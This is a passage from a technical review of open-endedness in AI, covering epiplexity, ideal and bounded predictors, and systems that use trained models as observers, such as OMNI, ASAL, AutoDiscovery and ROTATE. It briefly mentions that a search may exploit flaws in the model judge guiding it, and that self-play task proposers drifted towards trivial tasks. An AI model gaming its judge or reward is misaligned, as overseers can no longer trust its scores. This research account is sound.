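Hughes and colleagues allow observers' losses to count different errors, so observers who make identical predictions can still disagree about open-endedness. For example, two observers of a system that designs bridges might agree on the probability of every possible design, but one counts errors about the engineering and the other counts errors about the decoration. If the system soon runs out of new engineering but keeps developing its decoration in ways that build on earlier designs, it may be open-ended for the second observer but not the first.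 Solomonoff induction cannot settle this disagreement because it supplies probabilities, not a loss. Hughes and colleagues' account of interest therefore weakens their argument for convergence.

### An ideal predictor runs out of surprises

If all observers did approximate the ideal, they might agree that almost nothing is open-ended. Measure the loss in bits, as in the compression version of the definition, and let $K$ be the length of the shortest program that generates the system's whole output. This program never makes a wrong prediction, so it always contributes $2^{-K}$ to the total weight. The probability that the predictor gives to the true sequence can therefore never fall below $2^{-K}$, which means that

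$$\sum_{T=1}^{\infty}\ell(T-1,T)\leq K.$$

The sum runs along the diagonal of the loss table, so the ideal predictor's total loss is at most $K$ bits, even on an infinite sequence. If the system involves chance, a similar limit applies to the average excess loss, which is the loss beyond that of an observer who knew the true probabilities.

Because the total is finite, the surprise still to come must shrink towards zero. The surprise from one distant artifact cannot exceed the combined surprise from that artifact and all those leading up to it, so no cell in a row of the table can exceed the surprise that remains at that point. After some time, no future artifact, however distant, would surprise the predictor by even a tenth of a bit. A system could still satisfy the novelty condition literally, because the condition allows ever smaller increases, but a computable system cannot stay novel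 by any fixed amount.

*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) proposes that the novelty condition is redundant, because learning progress that never stagnates already implies novelty. This is correct if each new artifact lowers the loss on every later one by at least some fixed amount $\varepsilon$. The loss on artifact $T$ after $t$ artifacts must then be at least $\varepsilon(T-t-1)$, since it has to fall by at least $\varepsilon$ at every step without going below zero. This lower bound grows without limit as $T$ increases with $t$ fixed, so novelty follows. Novelty does not follow if progress can shrink to zero, as it does for the television with fixed noise. An ideal predictor's progress on a computable system must also eventually shrink to zero.

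The limit can still be very high. A one-megabyte program contains 8 million bits, enough to add a full bit to the predictor's loss on each of 8 million artifacts. If a system takes in outside information, for example from experiments, $K$ must also cover the source of that information. AlphaZero, however, needs little more than the rules of a game and a learning algorithm, and both are short. An ideal predictor has unlimited time for computation, which no person or model has, and could work out most of what follows from them, but expert players find the resulting policies surprising.

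### What a bounded observer can learn

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) replaced the ideal predictor with a bounded observer. They defined epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", as the amount of structure such an observer can extract from data.

The definition builds on the minimum description length principle, which prefers the explanation that makes the total description of the data shortest. That description consists of a program that captures the patterns, plus whatever details the program leaves unexplained. Let $B$ be a time limit, and let $\mathcal{P}_B$ contain every program that can, within $B$ steps, both give a probability to any possible dataset and generate random examples. For random data $X$, the best program is

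$$P^*=\underset{P\in\mathcal{P}_B}{\arg\min}\left\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}.$$

The two parts of its description are

$$S_B(X)=|P^*|,\qquad H_B(X)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P^*(X)}\right].$$

$S_B$ is the epiplexity, the length of the best program in bits. $H_B$ is the time-bounded entropy, the number of bits that still look random to the observer. A million fair coin flips have a million bits of entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can give heads and tails equal chances. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. Epiplexity is high only when a long program saves more bits than it adds.

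Raising the time limit can never lengthen the total description, because every program that met the old limit also meets the new one. But it can change how much of the description is structure and how much is noise.

Pseudorandom generators are an extreme case. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string, which no fast algorithm can reliably distinguish from coin flips. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but modern cryptography depends on them. Suppose a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. An observer with unlimited time could try all $2^{256}$ seeds, find the right one, and describe the output using that seed and the generator's code. An observer who already had the seed could do so at once, but to everyone else the output would look like a million bits of noise.

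Finzi and colleagues proved a general version of this for polynomial-time observers, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the data's length. For these observers, the output's time-bounded entropy is nearly its full length, while its epiplexity is close to constant. The output's Shannon entropy, the standard measure of information, does not depend on computing time and is only as many bits as the seed.

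If a television showed pseudorandom frames, a viewer without the seed would see static, and a viewer with the seed could predict every frame. The television would not be open-ended for either of them, because later frames would be no harder to predict than earlier ones. Observers of something pseudorandom can therefore disagree about whether it has structure but agree about whether it is open-ended.

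A short program can also produce data that a bounded observer needs a much longer program to predict. Finzi and colleagues suspect that there is no fixed limit on how much longer the observer's program must be, even if the observer has somewhat more time than the generating program. An ideal predictor stops being surprised after $K$ bits, but a bounded observer may have no such limit. They have proved only that if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, the epiplexity of some data sources grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length.

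### Measuring epiplexity

Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how much information the training puts into them. The simpler method, prequential coding, records the network's loss on each new item just before the network learns from it. The estimate is the total amount by which these losses exceed the finished network's losses on the same items. If the recorded losses on four successive items are 5, 4, 3 and 3 bits, and the finished network would lose 3 bits on each, the network has absorbed an estimated 3 bits. The estimate is close to zero for noise, because the loss never falls, and small for very simple data, because the loss falls almost immediately.

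The prequential estimate is not rigorous. A stricter method, requential coding, trains a student network on examples generated by a teacher network and adds up the differences between their predictions, but it is usually two to ten times slower. Prequential estimates are typically several times larger than requential ones, but the two methods rank datasets in mostly the same order by how much structure they contain.

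One experiment used cellular automata, rows of two-state cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Networks had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, they learned quickly, and entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30 they made no progress, so the data had high entropy but almost no epiplexity. Under rule 54 they kept finding patterns as they received more computation, and epiplexity was high. The three rules are almost equally simple to write down and take the same amount of computation to run, so the effort needed to produce an artifact is a poor guide to how much an observer can learn from it.

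In another test, networks had to predict the result of four steps of rule 30 on 32 cells, with some of the starting cells hidden. The computation needed to reach the lowest possible loss grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if the networks were testing every combination of hidden values. Epiplexity rose too, at least while few cells were hidden, because the networks had to learn to infer the missing cells, which the program that generated the data never had to do.

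Two equally capable observers may also learn different amounts from the same artifacts if they meet them in a different order. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games with the final board written either after the moves or before them. With the board first, the network has to infer how the game reached that position. The data were harder to predict in this order but had higher epiplexity at larger computing budgets. After further training, the board-first network was also more accurate at judging which side was ahead, although it did no better on chess puzzles.

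A stronger observer can even find less structure than a weaker one. On another task using rule 54, epiplexity at first rose with computing budget as networks learned to recognise moving patterns and predict their collisions. Above a certain budget, a network that worked through the intermediate steps did better, and epiplexity fell abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think it had probably learned the short rule itself. The weaker networks needed a long list of regularities because they lacked the compute to apply the rule repeatedly. Similarly, the alien in the aircraft example may use a few principles where an engineer uses many rules of thumb.

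Finzi and colleagues consider this reversal unusual and expect more computation to reveal more structure in most natural data. They also compared web text, chess games and small images at a budget of $6\times10^{18}$ arithmetic operations, using networks with up to 160 million parameters. The text had the most epiplexity and the images had the least, although the images contained the most information overall. Epiplexity made up a tiny fraction of the total information in all three datasets. More than 99% of the information in the images was noise to the networks, such as exact pixel values.

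### A sequence that passes one observer's limit first

A constructed example shows how bounded observers can disagree permanently. A system produces its artifacts in stages, and each stage has a pattern that builds on the previous one. Recognising the pattern in stage $k$ takes $10^k$ computational steps. A person can perform at most $10^6$ steps per stage, and a model at most $10^{12}$. Each stage contains 1,000 bits of data, which an observer who recognises the pattern can reduce to a 50-bit description but which otherwise look like noise.

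| Stages | Steps needed per stage | For the person | For the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | $10$ to $10^6$ | Learnable | Learnable |
| 7 to 12 | $10^7$ to $10^{12}$ | Noise | Learnable |
| 13 onwards | $10^{13}$ or more | Noise | Noise |

After 15 stages, the person has found 300 bits of structure and is left with 9,000 bits of noise. The model has found 600 bits of structure and is left with 3,000 bits of noise.

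In the person's loss table, the column for stage 7 is flat because seeing more earlier artifacts never enables the person to find its pattern. Learnability fails at stage 7 for the person and at stage 13 for the model, so the system may be open-ended for the model for twice as many stages as for the person. Watching for longer would not help them agree, because the person is limited by the computation available for each stage. Without outside help, the person also cannot tell stage 7 from stage 13, or either of them from real static. From stage 13 onwards, the model also cannot tell the stages from one another or from static without outside help.

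The gap depends on how quickly the patterns get harder. Here, an observer with a million times more computation gets six stages further. If the patterns became ten times harder only once every ten stages, it would get about sixty stages further.

In the example, each observer's step count includes the steps needed to find each pattern. Finzi and colleagues' formal definition limits how long the best program may run but ignores the time needed to find that program, while their measurements include the compute used in training. This difference matters when a pattern is hard to find but easy to use. A model that used $10^9$ steps to find the pattern in stage 9 could give the person its 50-bit description, and the person might need only a few steps to check it. If applying the pattern also took $10^9$ steps, the description alone would not make the stage predictable for the person.

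### Self-improving models and learnable novelty

Some researchers have started to use epiplexity to study models that generate their own training data. In self-play, for example, one language model can propose tasks, solve them and check the solutions. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that such a system keeps improving only if each round produces more information that the model can learn. The tasks must be neither so simple that they contain little structure nor so hard that they look like noise. In earlier self-play systems, the model proposing tasks sometimes drifted towards trivial ones, such as functions that return their input unchanged.

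The observer in their account is a language model with limits on its size and on how much computation it uses to answer. They measured epiplexity on three kinds of coding task: working out a program's output, finding an input that produces a given output, and writing a program to match given inputs and outputs. The program-writing tasks contained by far the most learnable information.

As the solver got larger, the learnable information first rose and then fell. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger solvers memorised the data instead of learning its structure, and they compare the result to the fall that Finzi and colleagues found. But the network in Finzi and colleagues' study had probably found a shorter rule rather than memorised the data. Under the formal definition, a program that stored the data would be longer and have higher epiplexity. Liu and colleagues' larger solvers may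 also have already learned more of the patterns, which would leave them less to learn. The estimate alone does not show which explanation is right, so a fall in epiplexity is not enough to show that a system has run out of interesting artifacts.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues followed the tasks over repeated rounds of self-play. The learnable information fluctuated sharply instead of rising steadily, while the solver got worse and the proposed problems became less varied. They recommend increasing the model's capacity as its data becomes more complex, making improvements in solving carry over to proposing and checking, and having the system seek outside information. In the staged example, growing capacity would keep moving the model's limit to later stages, while the person's limit would stay at stage 6. Liu and colleagues describe their experiments as diagnostic and note that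 other researchers have not yet widely validated epiplexity as a measure.

Yanbo Zhang and Michael Levin use a much simpler observer in *Intelligence from Learnable Novelty* (2026). *Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026) describes how this observer passes its input through a fixed set of random nonlinear functions, then finds the weighted sums of the results that best predict the system's outputs. The score depends on the sizes and variety of those weights. It approximates epiplexity closely enough for Zhang and Levin's purpose and takes little compute, so a network can learn to increase it directly.

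Zhang and Levin's score rests on the strong assumption that the observer can refit its weights but never learn new features. Any pattern that weighted sums of its random features cannot capture will look like noise, even if a person or a more flexible model could easily detect it. The score therefore measures what this particular observer can learn.

Vivekananda and colleagues also show that two summaries with the same score can differ greatly in usefulness. For example, suppose a task depends only on the first of three independent coin flips. One summary keeps the first and second flips, and another keeps the second and third. An observer who sees all three flips gives both summaries the same score, but the first summary allows perfect answers and the second allows only guesses. If the observer sees only the first two flips, the first summary scores higher.

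They found a related effect when they trained image networks to increase the score. When the observer saw partly hidden views instead of whole images, the accuracy of a simple classifier built on the network's output rose from 3.19% to 7.02%. They also changed how they prepared the images and calibrated the score, so the new views may not account for the whole gain. A different objective made the output much easier for an observer to predict. It reduced the error on new images by 83.51%, compared with 18.56%, but the classifier's accuracy was only 3.30%.

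## Systems that use a trained model as the observer

Researchers have used trained models as observers in systems that invent tasks for simulated robots, search for lifelike patterns, and test hypotheses about datasets. The models have three roles, each of which requires different evidence.

A trained model can serve as what Hughes and colleagues call a proxy observer, an observer inside the system that guides it towards artifacts that the real, outside observer will find novel and learnable. Designers used to rely on simple signals for this, such as the error in an agent's forecast of its own reward. A language model can instead predict what people will find interesting, and the prediction is wrong if they disagree.

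A model can also be used only to rate or describe what the system has produced, as a human researcher might, without influencing what the system produces next. The model is still wrong when it disagrees with people, but its mistakes do less damage because people can rate the same artifacts themselves later.

In the third role, the model is itself the observer, and researchers want to know what is novel and learnable for that model. People can disagree with the model without either being wrong, like the mouse and the engineer who look at the same aircraft designs. The evidence has to come from the model's own losses, not from its agreement with people. Some systems mix these roles, and their designers do not always say which one they intend.

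### Language models that choose the next task

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) used a language model as a proxy observer to train agents in worlds with more tasks than they could ever practise. An established method chooses tasks by learning progress, meaning the recent change in the agent's success rate. This avoids tasks that are much too hard or already mastered, but an agent trained this way could still spend all its time learning to arrange silverware in slightly different ways.

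Their main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They chose 15 tasks that they considered interesting and added 90 boring ones, most of them repeats such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood. They also added 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed.

During training, the software keeps a fast and a slow running average of the agent's success rate on each task. The larger the gap between the two averages, the more weight the task gets. GPT-3 then receives a description of the world, some examples of good choices, a list of what the agent already does well, and the candidate tasks. It predicts which candidates people would find interesting. The software multiplies the weight of each task GPT-3 predicts to be boring by 0.001, then draws the next task at random in proportion to the weights. If the 105 interesting and boring tasks all had the same gap, the agent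 would practise an interesting one 14% of the time without GPT-3's predictions and 99.4% with them.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the method in BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, and in AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen. The kitchen had no fixed list of tasks, so GPT-4 generated tasks and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs.

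| How the system chose tasks | Crafter | BabyAI | AI2-THOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 4 | 2 |
| By learning progress and a language model's judgment | 82 | 8 | 13 |

In Crafter, the agent learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks with the language model's help and 9 without it. The kitchen results are harder to interpret because the researchers tested agents only on tasks that had come up in training. The other two methods used random combinations of conditions, most of which were too difficult, so part of GPT-4's advantage may come from proposing easier tasks.

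To check the language model's judgment, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with an "oracle" they had designed, and the agents did almost equally well with either. But the researchers had also decided which tasks were boring, so the comparison shows that the model can recover a distinction they built into the test, not that other people would draw the same one.

In OMNI, the model's judgment concerns novelty, since it depends on what the agent can already do. OMNI's measure of learning progress tracks whether the agent is getting better at a task. This differs from learnability, which is about whether an observer gets better at predicting later tasks. OMNI does not test whether a person watching the sequence of tasks would get better at predicting them. Its measure of learning progress also ignores the direction of change, so tasks the agent is forgetting get extra weight as well as tasks it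 is learning. This is useful for training, but it means that a high score is not evidence that the agent is learning.

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach by having language models write each task as a program for a physics simulator. The system keeps an archive of every task it has tried. In each cycle, it picks one task at random and retrieves the most similar ones, both solved and failed. A language model reads these and describes a new task that should be interesting and within the agent's reach. A language model then writes code for the world, the reward and the test of success, with up to five attempts to fix errors.

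In a second judgment, a model compares the new task with its closest matches in the archive and decides whether it is interestingly different. If it is not, the system discards it. Otherwise, an agent trains on the task, starting from the skills of an agent that solved a similar one. For example, after agents had learned to cross one bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the system proposed a bridge with both. When an agent failed an obstacle course, the system proposed one with fewer obstacles.

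In one run, agents solved 16 tasks and failed 6, and the second judgment rejected only one. Most of the selection therefore seems to happen when the model proposes a task. Faldor and colleagues ran a comparison without any model of interestingness, but they removed both the request for interesting proposals and the second judgment, so the result does not show how much each contributes.

The full system produced more varied tasks than this comparison system. It also scored higher on a measure of progress that counts tasks that are solvable, suitably difficult and interesting. But a foundation model judged which tasks were interesting, and models also guided the full system, so it had an obvious advantage over a system not designed to satisfy such a judge. The measure of variety does not have this problem, but the researchers calculated it from runs in which they assumed that agents could solve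 every task, so those runs could not show whether even the agents could learn the tasks.

Faldor and colleagues also asked 50 people to judge whether an agent had completed its task. The participants' judgments matched the system's automatic test of success 72.7% of the time. Because they judged task completion, the study does not show whether people agree with the model about what is interesting.

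### Novelty measured by an image model

In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) used CLIP, a model trained on images and text from the internet, to do much of the watching that artificial-life researchers used to do themselves. CLIP turns a picture into a vector, a long list of numbers, and pictures with similar content get similar vectors. Their method, ASAL, treats these vectors as a stand-in for how a person would represent the same pictures.

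To score a simulation, ASAL saves images of it at successive times and has CLIP turn each one into a vector, $z_T$. It then compares each image with the most similar earlier one. The score can be written as

$$\mathbb{E}_T\left[1-\max_{T'<T}\langle z_T,z_{T'}\rangle\right],$$

where $\langle z_T,z_{T'}\rangle$ is the similarity of two images and equals 1 if their vectors are the same. An image whose closest predecessor has a similarity of 0.95 contributes 0.05 to the average.

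Kumar and colleagues calculated this score for all 262,144 rules in a family of two-dimensional cellular automata that includes Conway's Game of Life. CLIP did not influence the simulations, but its scores determined which ones the researchers would examine, so it was partly an instrument and partly a proxy.

The highest-scoring rules produced patterns that neither settled down nor grew out of control. The Game of Life ranked in the top 5%, but this is weak support for the score because about 13,000 rules ranked that high. Kumar and colleagues did not try the same search on Lenia, a smoother relative of the Game of Life, or on simulated flocks, because early experiments suggested that novelty was hard to sustain in those systems.

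In a related search for a varied set of simulations, the researchers compared CLIP with another image model, DINOv2, and with comparing pixels. CLIP seemed slightly better than DINOv2 at finding variety that people would recognise, and both were clearly better than comparing pixels. The researchers judged this by eye, without independent raters.

ASAL's score measures only novelty. CLIP would probably give all the frames of television static similar vectors, so static would score low. But a slideshow of unrelated photographs would score high, even though the earlier pictures would not help anyone predict the next. The score differs from novelty in Hughes and colleagues' definition, since an image can be unlike all earlier ones without being harder to predict than they were. It is closer to Sigaud and colleagues' requirement that something new keep appearing.

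With CLIP, too, only finitely many images can contribute more than a given amount of novelty, such as 0.05. Its vectors, when scaled to the same length, lie on a sphere with a fixed number of dimensions, and only finitely many points fit on that sphere at least a given distance apart. Unlike an ideal predictor, which runs out of surprises because it learns the pattern, CLIP reaches this limit because it can represent only so many differences. With hundreds of dimensions, however, the limit may be far more images than any real simulation produces.

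Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, added a second model that generates the search's next target. Their system, ASAL++, starts with a phrase such as "a caterpillar" and adjusts a Lenia simulation until its images match the phrase, as scored by CLIP. Gemma-3, a video and text model, then processes video of the simulation and generates a new phrase. The search adjusts the simulation to match the new phrase, and the cycle repeats.

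They tried two versions, each with nine starting phrases. In one, the simulation had to match only the newest phrase. In the other, it had to match all the phrases so far in order, and Gemma-3 also received the full list.

The version with only the newest phrase had a slightly higher average novelty score, 0.052 compared with 0.049. Its score rose by 0.009 on average between the first and last simulations, although it fell for two of the nine starting phrases. But its stages were mostly unrelated to each other. In one run, a purple glider had disappeared by the second stage, and later stages looked nothing like the earlier ones. With the full list, the stages followed more coherently, from a microbe to clusters of microbes to moving clusters, but the average score hardly changed. The search also sometimes got stuck. In the run that began with "a flower", Gemma-3 used the word "fragment" in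 each of its last four proposals.

This looks like a trade-off between novelty and learnability, because coherent stages should make the next stage easier to predict. However, Baid and colleagues judged coherence by eye and did not measure learnability. Their score, like the original, measures only visual novelty.

### A model that interprets without steering

*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, uses a language model as an observer only for measurement. The system is a grid world whose inhabitants are also language models. They need food to survive, have limited lifespans, and can reproduce and exchange messages. They can also write texts, which are the artifacts and remain in the world after the writer dies.

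Another language model, which the researchers call the AI Anthropologist, reads the records after a run has ended. It labels the agents' behaviour, describes the groups they form, sorts the texts into categories, and builds a family tree of which texts descend from which. Nothing it writes goes back into the world. The researchers contrast this with "interventionist" evaluators such as OMNI's, which change the system they are judging and can hide what that system would have done by itself.

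The Anthropologist found cooperative norms, division of labour, attempts at government, and branching families of texts. In one family, notes about first encounters led to proposals for cooperation, then to a formal protocol for sharing energy and a detailed master plan. Another series recorded a political conflict, in which an order for all beings to report to a certain location was followed by declarations of independence and finally a threat to destroy unauthorised collaborations.

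*TerraLingua* defines open-endedness as continued novelty in which agents also keep and build on earlier innovations. The family trees address this second requirement, which is closer to learnability than ASAL's score is. But a text can clearly derive from an earlier one and still differ from it in ways that no reader of the earlier text could have predicted. To test learnability, the Anthropologist would have to predict later texts after reading different amounts of the history, but it is used to interpret existing texts.

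The researchers developed the categories and rating scales by examining early runs, then fixed them for the later analysis. This is close to Stepney and Hickinbotham's procedure, but it conflicts with Hughes and colleagues' rule that the observer must fix the loss in advance. Fixed categories may also miss kinds of innovation that did not occur in the early runs. The researchers published the records, so others can look for such gaps and compare the model's interpretations with their own.

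### Searching for what changes a model's mind

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) built *AutoDiscovery*, also called AutoDS, to look for findings that change a language model's own beliefs. They chose not to model human interest because, they argued, scientists often disagree about what is interesting, so an automated version of that judgment would be unreliable. They describe the goal as expanding the model's knowledge frontier, which makes the model itself the observer. But they also hope that findings that surprise the model will be useful to scientists, which would make the model a proxy for them.

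The system receives a dataset but no research question. Agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o propose a hypothesis and an experiment, write and run the code, and analyse the results. The software prompts the model several times to judge whether the hypothesis is true, both before and after showing it the results. The model's answers vary at random, so the share of "true" answers indicates how strongly it believes the hypothesis.

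If the model answers "true" $k$ times out of $n$ before seeing the results and $k'$ times out of $n$ afterwards, the two estimates of its belief are

$$\frac{1+k}{2+n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1+k+k'}{2+2n}.$$

A surprise occurs when the estimate crosses one half. Suppose the model answers "true" 8 times out of 10 beforehand, giving an estimate of 0.75, and 1 time out of 10 afterwards. The second estimate is 10/22, or about 0.45, so this counts as a surprise. Three "true" answers afterwards would give about 0.55, which would not count, even though most of the new answers would be "false". The second estimate includes the answers from both rounds, so the stronger the initial belief, the more the answers must shift to produce a surprise.

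The surprises then guide a tree search. Each new hypothesis branches off an earlier one, and the model reads the hypotheses and results along that branch before proposing it. The search chooses where to continue by comparing

$$\frac{\text{surprises in the branch}}{N}+C\sqrt{\frac{2\log N_{\text{parent}}}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of visits to the branch, $N_{\text{parent}}$ is the number of visits to the branch it came from, and $C$ is a constant. The first term favours branches that have produced many surprises, and the second favours those that the search has rarely visited. The search does not take into account how large each surprise was.

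Agarwal and colleagues tested the system on 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, with 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5–29% more surprises than other search methods and did best on 17 of the datasets. Two annotators checked 175 experiments from one dataset and judged about 98% of them valid and correctly carried out, so faulty experiments probably caused few of the surprises there.

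They also ran the most direct comparison with human judgement of any system in this group. They repeated the search with three other rewards, which came from asking the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. They pooled 1,620 hypotheses from four datasets. Three people with a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical field assessed each hypothesis for surprise, and a further study collected ratings of interest and usefulness. The table shows the average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

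| What the search rewarded | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change in the model's belief | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| The model calling it surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| The model calling it interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| The model calling it useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Changes in the model's belief predicted human surprise far better than the model's own description of what was surprising. The score was similar for annotators with low, medium and high familiarity with the subject, at 0.64, 0.66 and 0.62. The overall score of 0.67 is higher than all three, so it cannot be their simple average. Agreement among the annotators ranged from 0.51 to 0.71, depending on their familiarity.

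But the hypotheses that surprised people most were no more interesting or useful to them than the others. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too vague to guide a search. Another possibility is that nearly all reasonable hypotheses about these datasets seem fairly interesting, so the ratings could not reveal a difference. In either case, the study supports using the model's surprise as a proxy for human surprise, but not for interest or usefulness.

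AutoDiscovery measures something close to novelty but does not test learnability. When the software prompts the model for its initial belief, it provides only the hypothesis, not the earlier discoveries. The model that judges hypotheses is therefore a frozen observer with no record of the past, although the model that proposes them sees part of the history. A reworded finding could count as surprising again, so the researchers have to remove duplicates after the search. The system accumulates findings that would expand the model's knowledge, but the model does not learn from them during the search.

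A small change would let the software test learnability. It could prompt the model for each initial belief twice, once with the earlier discoveries and once without them. If the model predicted the results of later experiments better with the discoveries, this would be evidence that the sequence was learnable for it.

### An observer that learns from the artifacts

In Wang, Rahman and colleagues' *ROTATE* (2025), by contrast, the observer learns. The researchers wanted to train an agent to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in games such as Overcooked, in which players prepare meals together. One part of the system keeps generating new teammates, and the agent trains with each of them. Wang and colleagues argue that this meets Hughes and colleagues' definition, with the teammates as artifacts and the agent as the observer.

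The generator searches for teammates with whom the agent has a lot of room to improve. It measures this room by regret, which is the difference between a teammate's score with its best possible partner and its score with the agent. If a teammate scores 100 with its best partner and 40 with the agent, the regret is 60. The agent then trains with the new teammates to reduce its regret, and the generator searches for the agent's remaining weaknesses.

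High regret does not guarantee that the agent can learn anything. A teammate could cooperate with its ideal partner but sabotage everyone else, and the agent would do badly whatever it tried. For the agent, this teammate would be like television static. Wang and colleagues therefore also reward the generator for the score that a teammate achieves with its best partner, multiplied by a number $\lambda$. They prove that the resulting teammate's score with its best partner is at least

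$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+1}R_{\max}+\frac{1}{\lambda+1}R_{\min},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest score that any teammate can reach with its best partner and $R_{\min}$ is the lowest that any can reach with the agent. If these are 100 and 0 and $\lambda$ is 3, the guaranteed score is 75. A teammate could still cooperate from the start of a game but turn to sabotage in situations that arise only with the agent. The final version of ROTATE therefore applies the requirement to every situation that comes up in training.

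The trained agent cooperated better with unfamiliar teammates than agents trained by other methods. This shows that practice with some teammates helped with others, which is closer to learnability than anything the other systems measure. It doesn't fully meet the learnability condition, because regret measures cooperation rather than prediction, and the unfamiliar teammates were not later items in the same sequence. Researchers could come closer to testing the condition by pairing saved copies of the agent with every later teammate, which would produce a loss table with regret as the loss.

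ROTATE's claim does not depend on human opinion. The teammates could all seem alike to someone watching the game and still be novel and learnable for the agent.

### How each role ties a search to people

A proxy such as OMNI's learned what is interesting from text people wrote before its training ended. This gives a search better guidance than a simple formula, but people's interests change as they make discoveries. Before public-key cryptography was invented in the 1970s, for example, there was little reason to think factoring large numbers would be useful. A model trained only on text from before then might have steered a search away from factoring, and nobody would have noticed what the search missed.

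Faldor and colleagues suggest that a judge could go beyond its training data if it also drew on a growing archive of discoveries, but they leave this for future research. Zhang and colleagues propose updating the judge with new human ratings, partly because they expect a search to exploit the flaws in any judge used to guide it. New ratings would keep the judge consistent with people's current interests, but only if people can still assess what the system produces.

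A model rewarded for finding what surprises it also starts with beliefs close to people's, because those beliefs come largely from human writing. But nothing in the reward keeps them close. A model that knows less than the experts will be surprised by some things they already know, while one that knows more will pass over findings that would have been new to them. Agarwal and colleagues expect models' knowledge to approach that of humans quickly. If a model came to know more than humans, further improvement would make it a worse guide to what surprises them.

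This problem could exist even with a score of 0.67. Suppose that 60 findings in a dataset would surprise experts, and that the model rates 30 findings as surprising, of which 20 would also surprise the experts. Two-thirds of the model's selections would then surprise experts, but the search would miss 40 of the 60 findings that experts would find surprising. To measure such omissions, researchers would have to show experts a sample of the findings that the model did not rate as surprising, and repeat the study whenever they changed the model.

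## How far models and people agree on what is novel or interesting

Agarwal and colleagues compared people's judgments with those of the model that guided the search in their own system. Other researchers have asked people and models to judge the same mathematical problems or research proposals outside such a system. These studies need a human baseline, because people also disagree with one another. If two experts make the same choice 70% of the time, a model that matches one of them 70% of the time agrees with that expert as often as the other expert does. Unless a later result shows who was right, lower agreement means only that the observers differ.

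### Mathematical problems

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) recruited 63 people with college-level experience of mathematics. The researchers took eight problems from American school competitions, wrote a variant of each, and added two control problems. Each participant saw ten of the 18 problems, thought about each for at least a minute, and rated how interesting and how difficult it was from 0 to 100. Twelve language models rated the same problems, typically 20 times each.

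The researchers averaged the ratings of each problem and calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation in people's averages that a model's averages account for. For ratings of interest, $R^2$ ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 depending on the model. When they split the participants into two halves, one half's averages accounted for 0.72 of the variation in the other's, so the best models, from the company Mistral, matched people about as well as people matched one another. The human figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.87. There were also only 18 problems, so a few obvious cases, such as "What is 28 + 13?", could produce much of the agreement.

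People's ratings of a single problem vary more than a model's do. Suppose three people rate a problem 20, 50 and 80, while a model rates it 50 three times. The averages are the same, but two of the model's ratings would have to move by 30 points to match the people's, so the two sets are 20 points apart per rating on average. By this measure, two random halves of the participants were 9.5 points apart. The closest model, the small Mistral 7B, was 12.4 points from the participants, and GPT-5 was 21.2. Mishra and colleagues also tried every combination of the twelve models. Three Mistral models pooled with OpenAI's o3 were 9.1 points from the participants, about as close as people are to one another. A search that relies on one model's opinion could therefore miss problems that some people would find very interesting and others would not.

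The models' interest ratings also seemed to differ from people's. Many models gave high interest ratings to problems they also rated as difficult. For reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, the $R^2$ between interest and difficulty was about 0.9 or higher. For individual people it averaged 0.47, although some of the difference may come from noise in people's ratings. A search that used a reasoning model to find interesting problems might therefore produce harder and harder ones, whether or not people cared about them.

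In a separate survey, 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad rated how much factors such as a simple and elegant statement make a problem interesting. Their answers for each factor ranged from "not important" to "very important". Most models chose only one or two of the options for each factor, even when the researchers asked them 50 times.

Open-ended systems need judgments about artifacts that people did not make, and models agreed with people much less about these. Mishra and colleagues had three models write competition problems, removed the invalid ones, and showed a selection to 30 new participants without saying who wrote them. Participants found the problems fairly interesting, with average ratings of about 59 to 63 for the three models. But GPT-OSS-120B, the model that best predicted these ratings, reached an $R^2$ of only about 0.11, which could have arisen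 by chance. The models that had agreed best with people on human-written problems did no better than the others on model-written ones. People may also agree less with one another about model-written problems, which would limit how well any model could predict their ratings.

A model judge might also favour text written by models, whatever its content. Correlations within a set of model-written problems cannot reveal this, because adding ten points to the judge's score for every problem would not change its correlation with people's ratings. To detect it, researchers would have to include both human-written and model-written items in the same comparison and check whether model judges choose the model-written ones more often than people do.

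### Proposals for safety research

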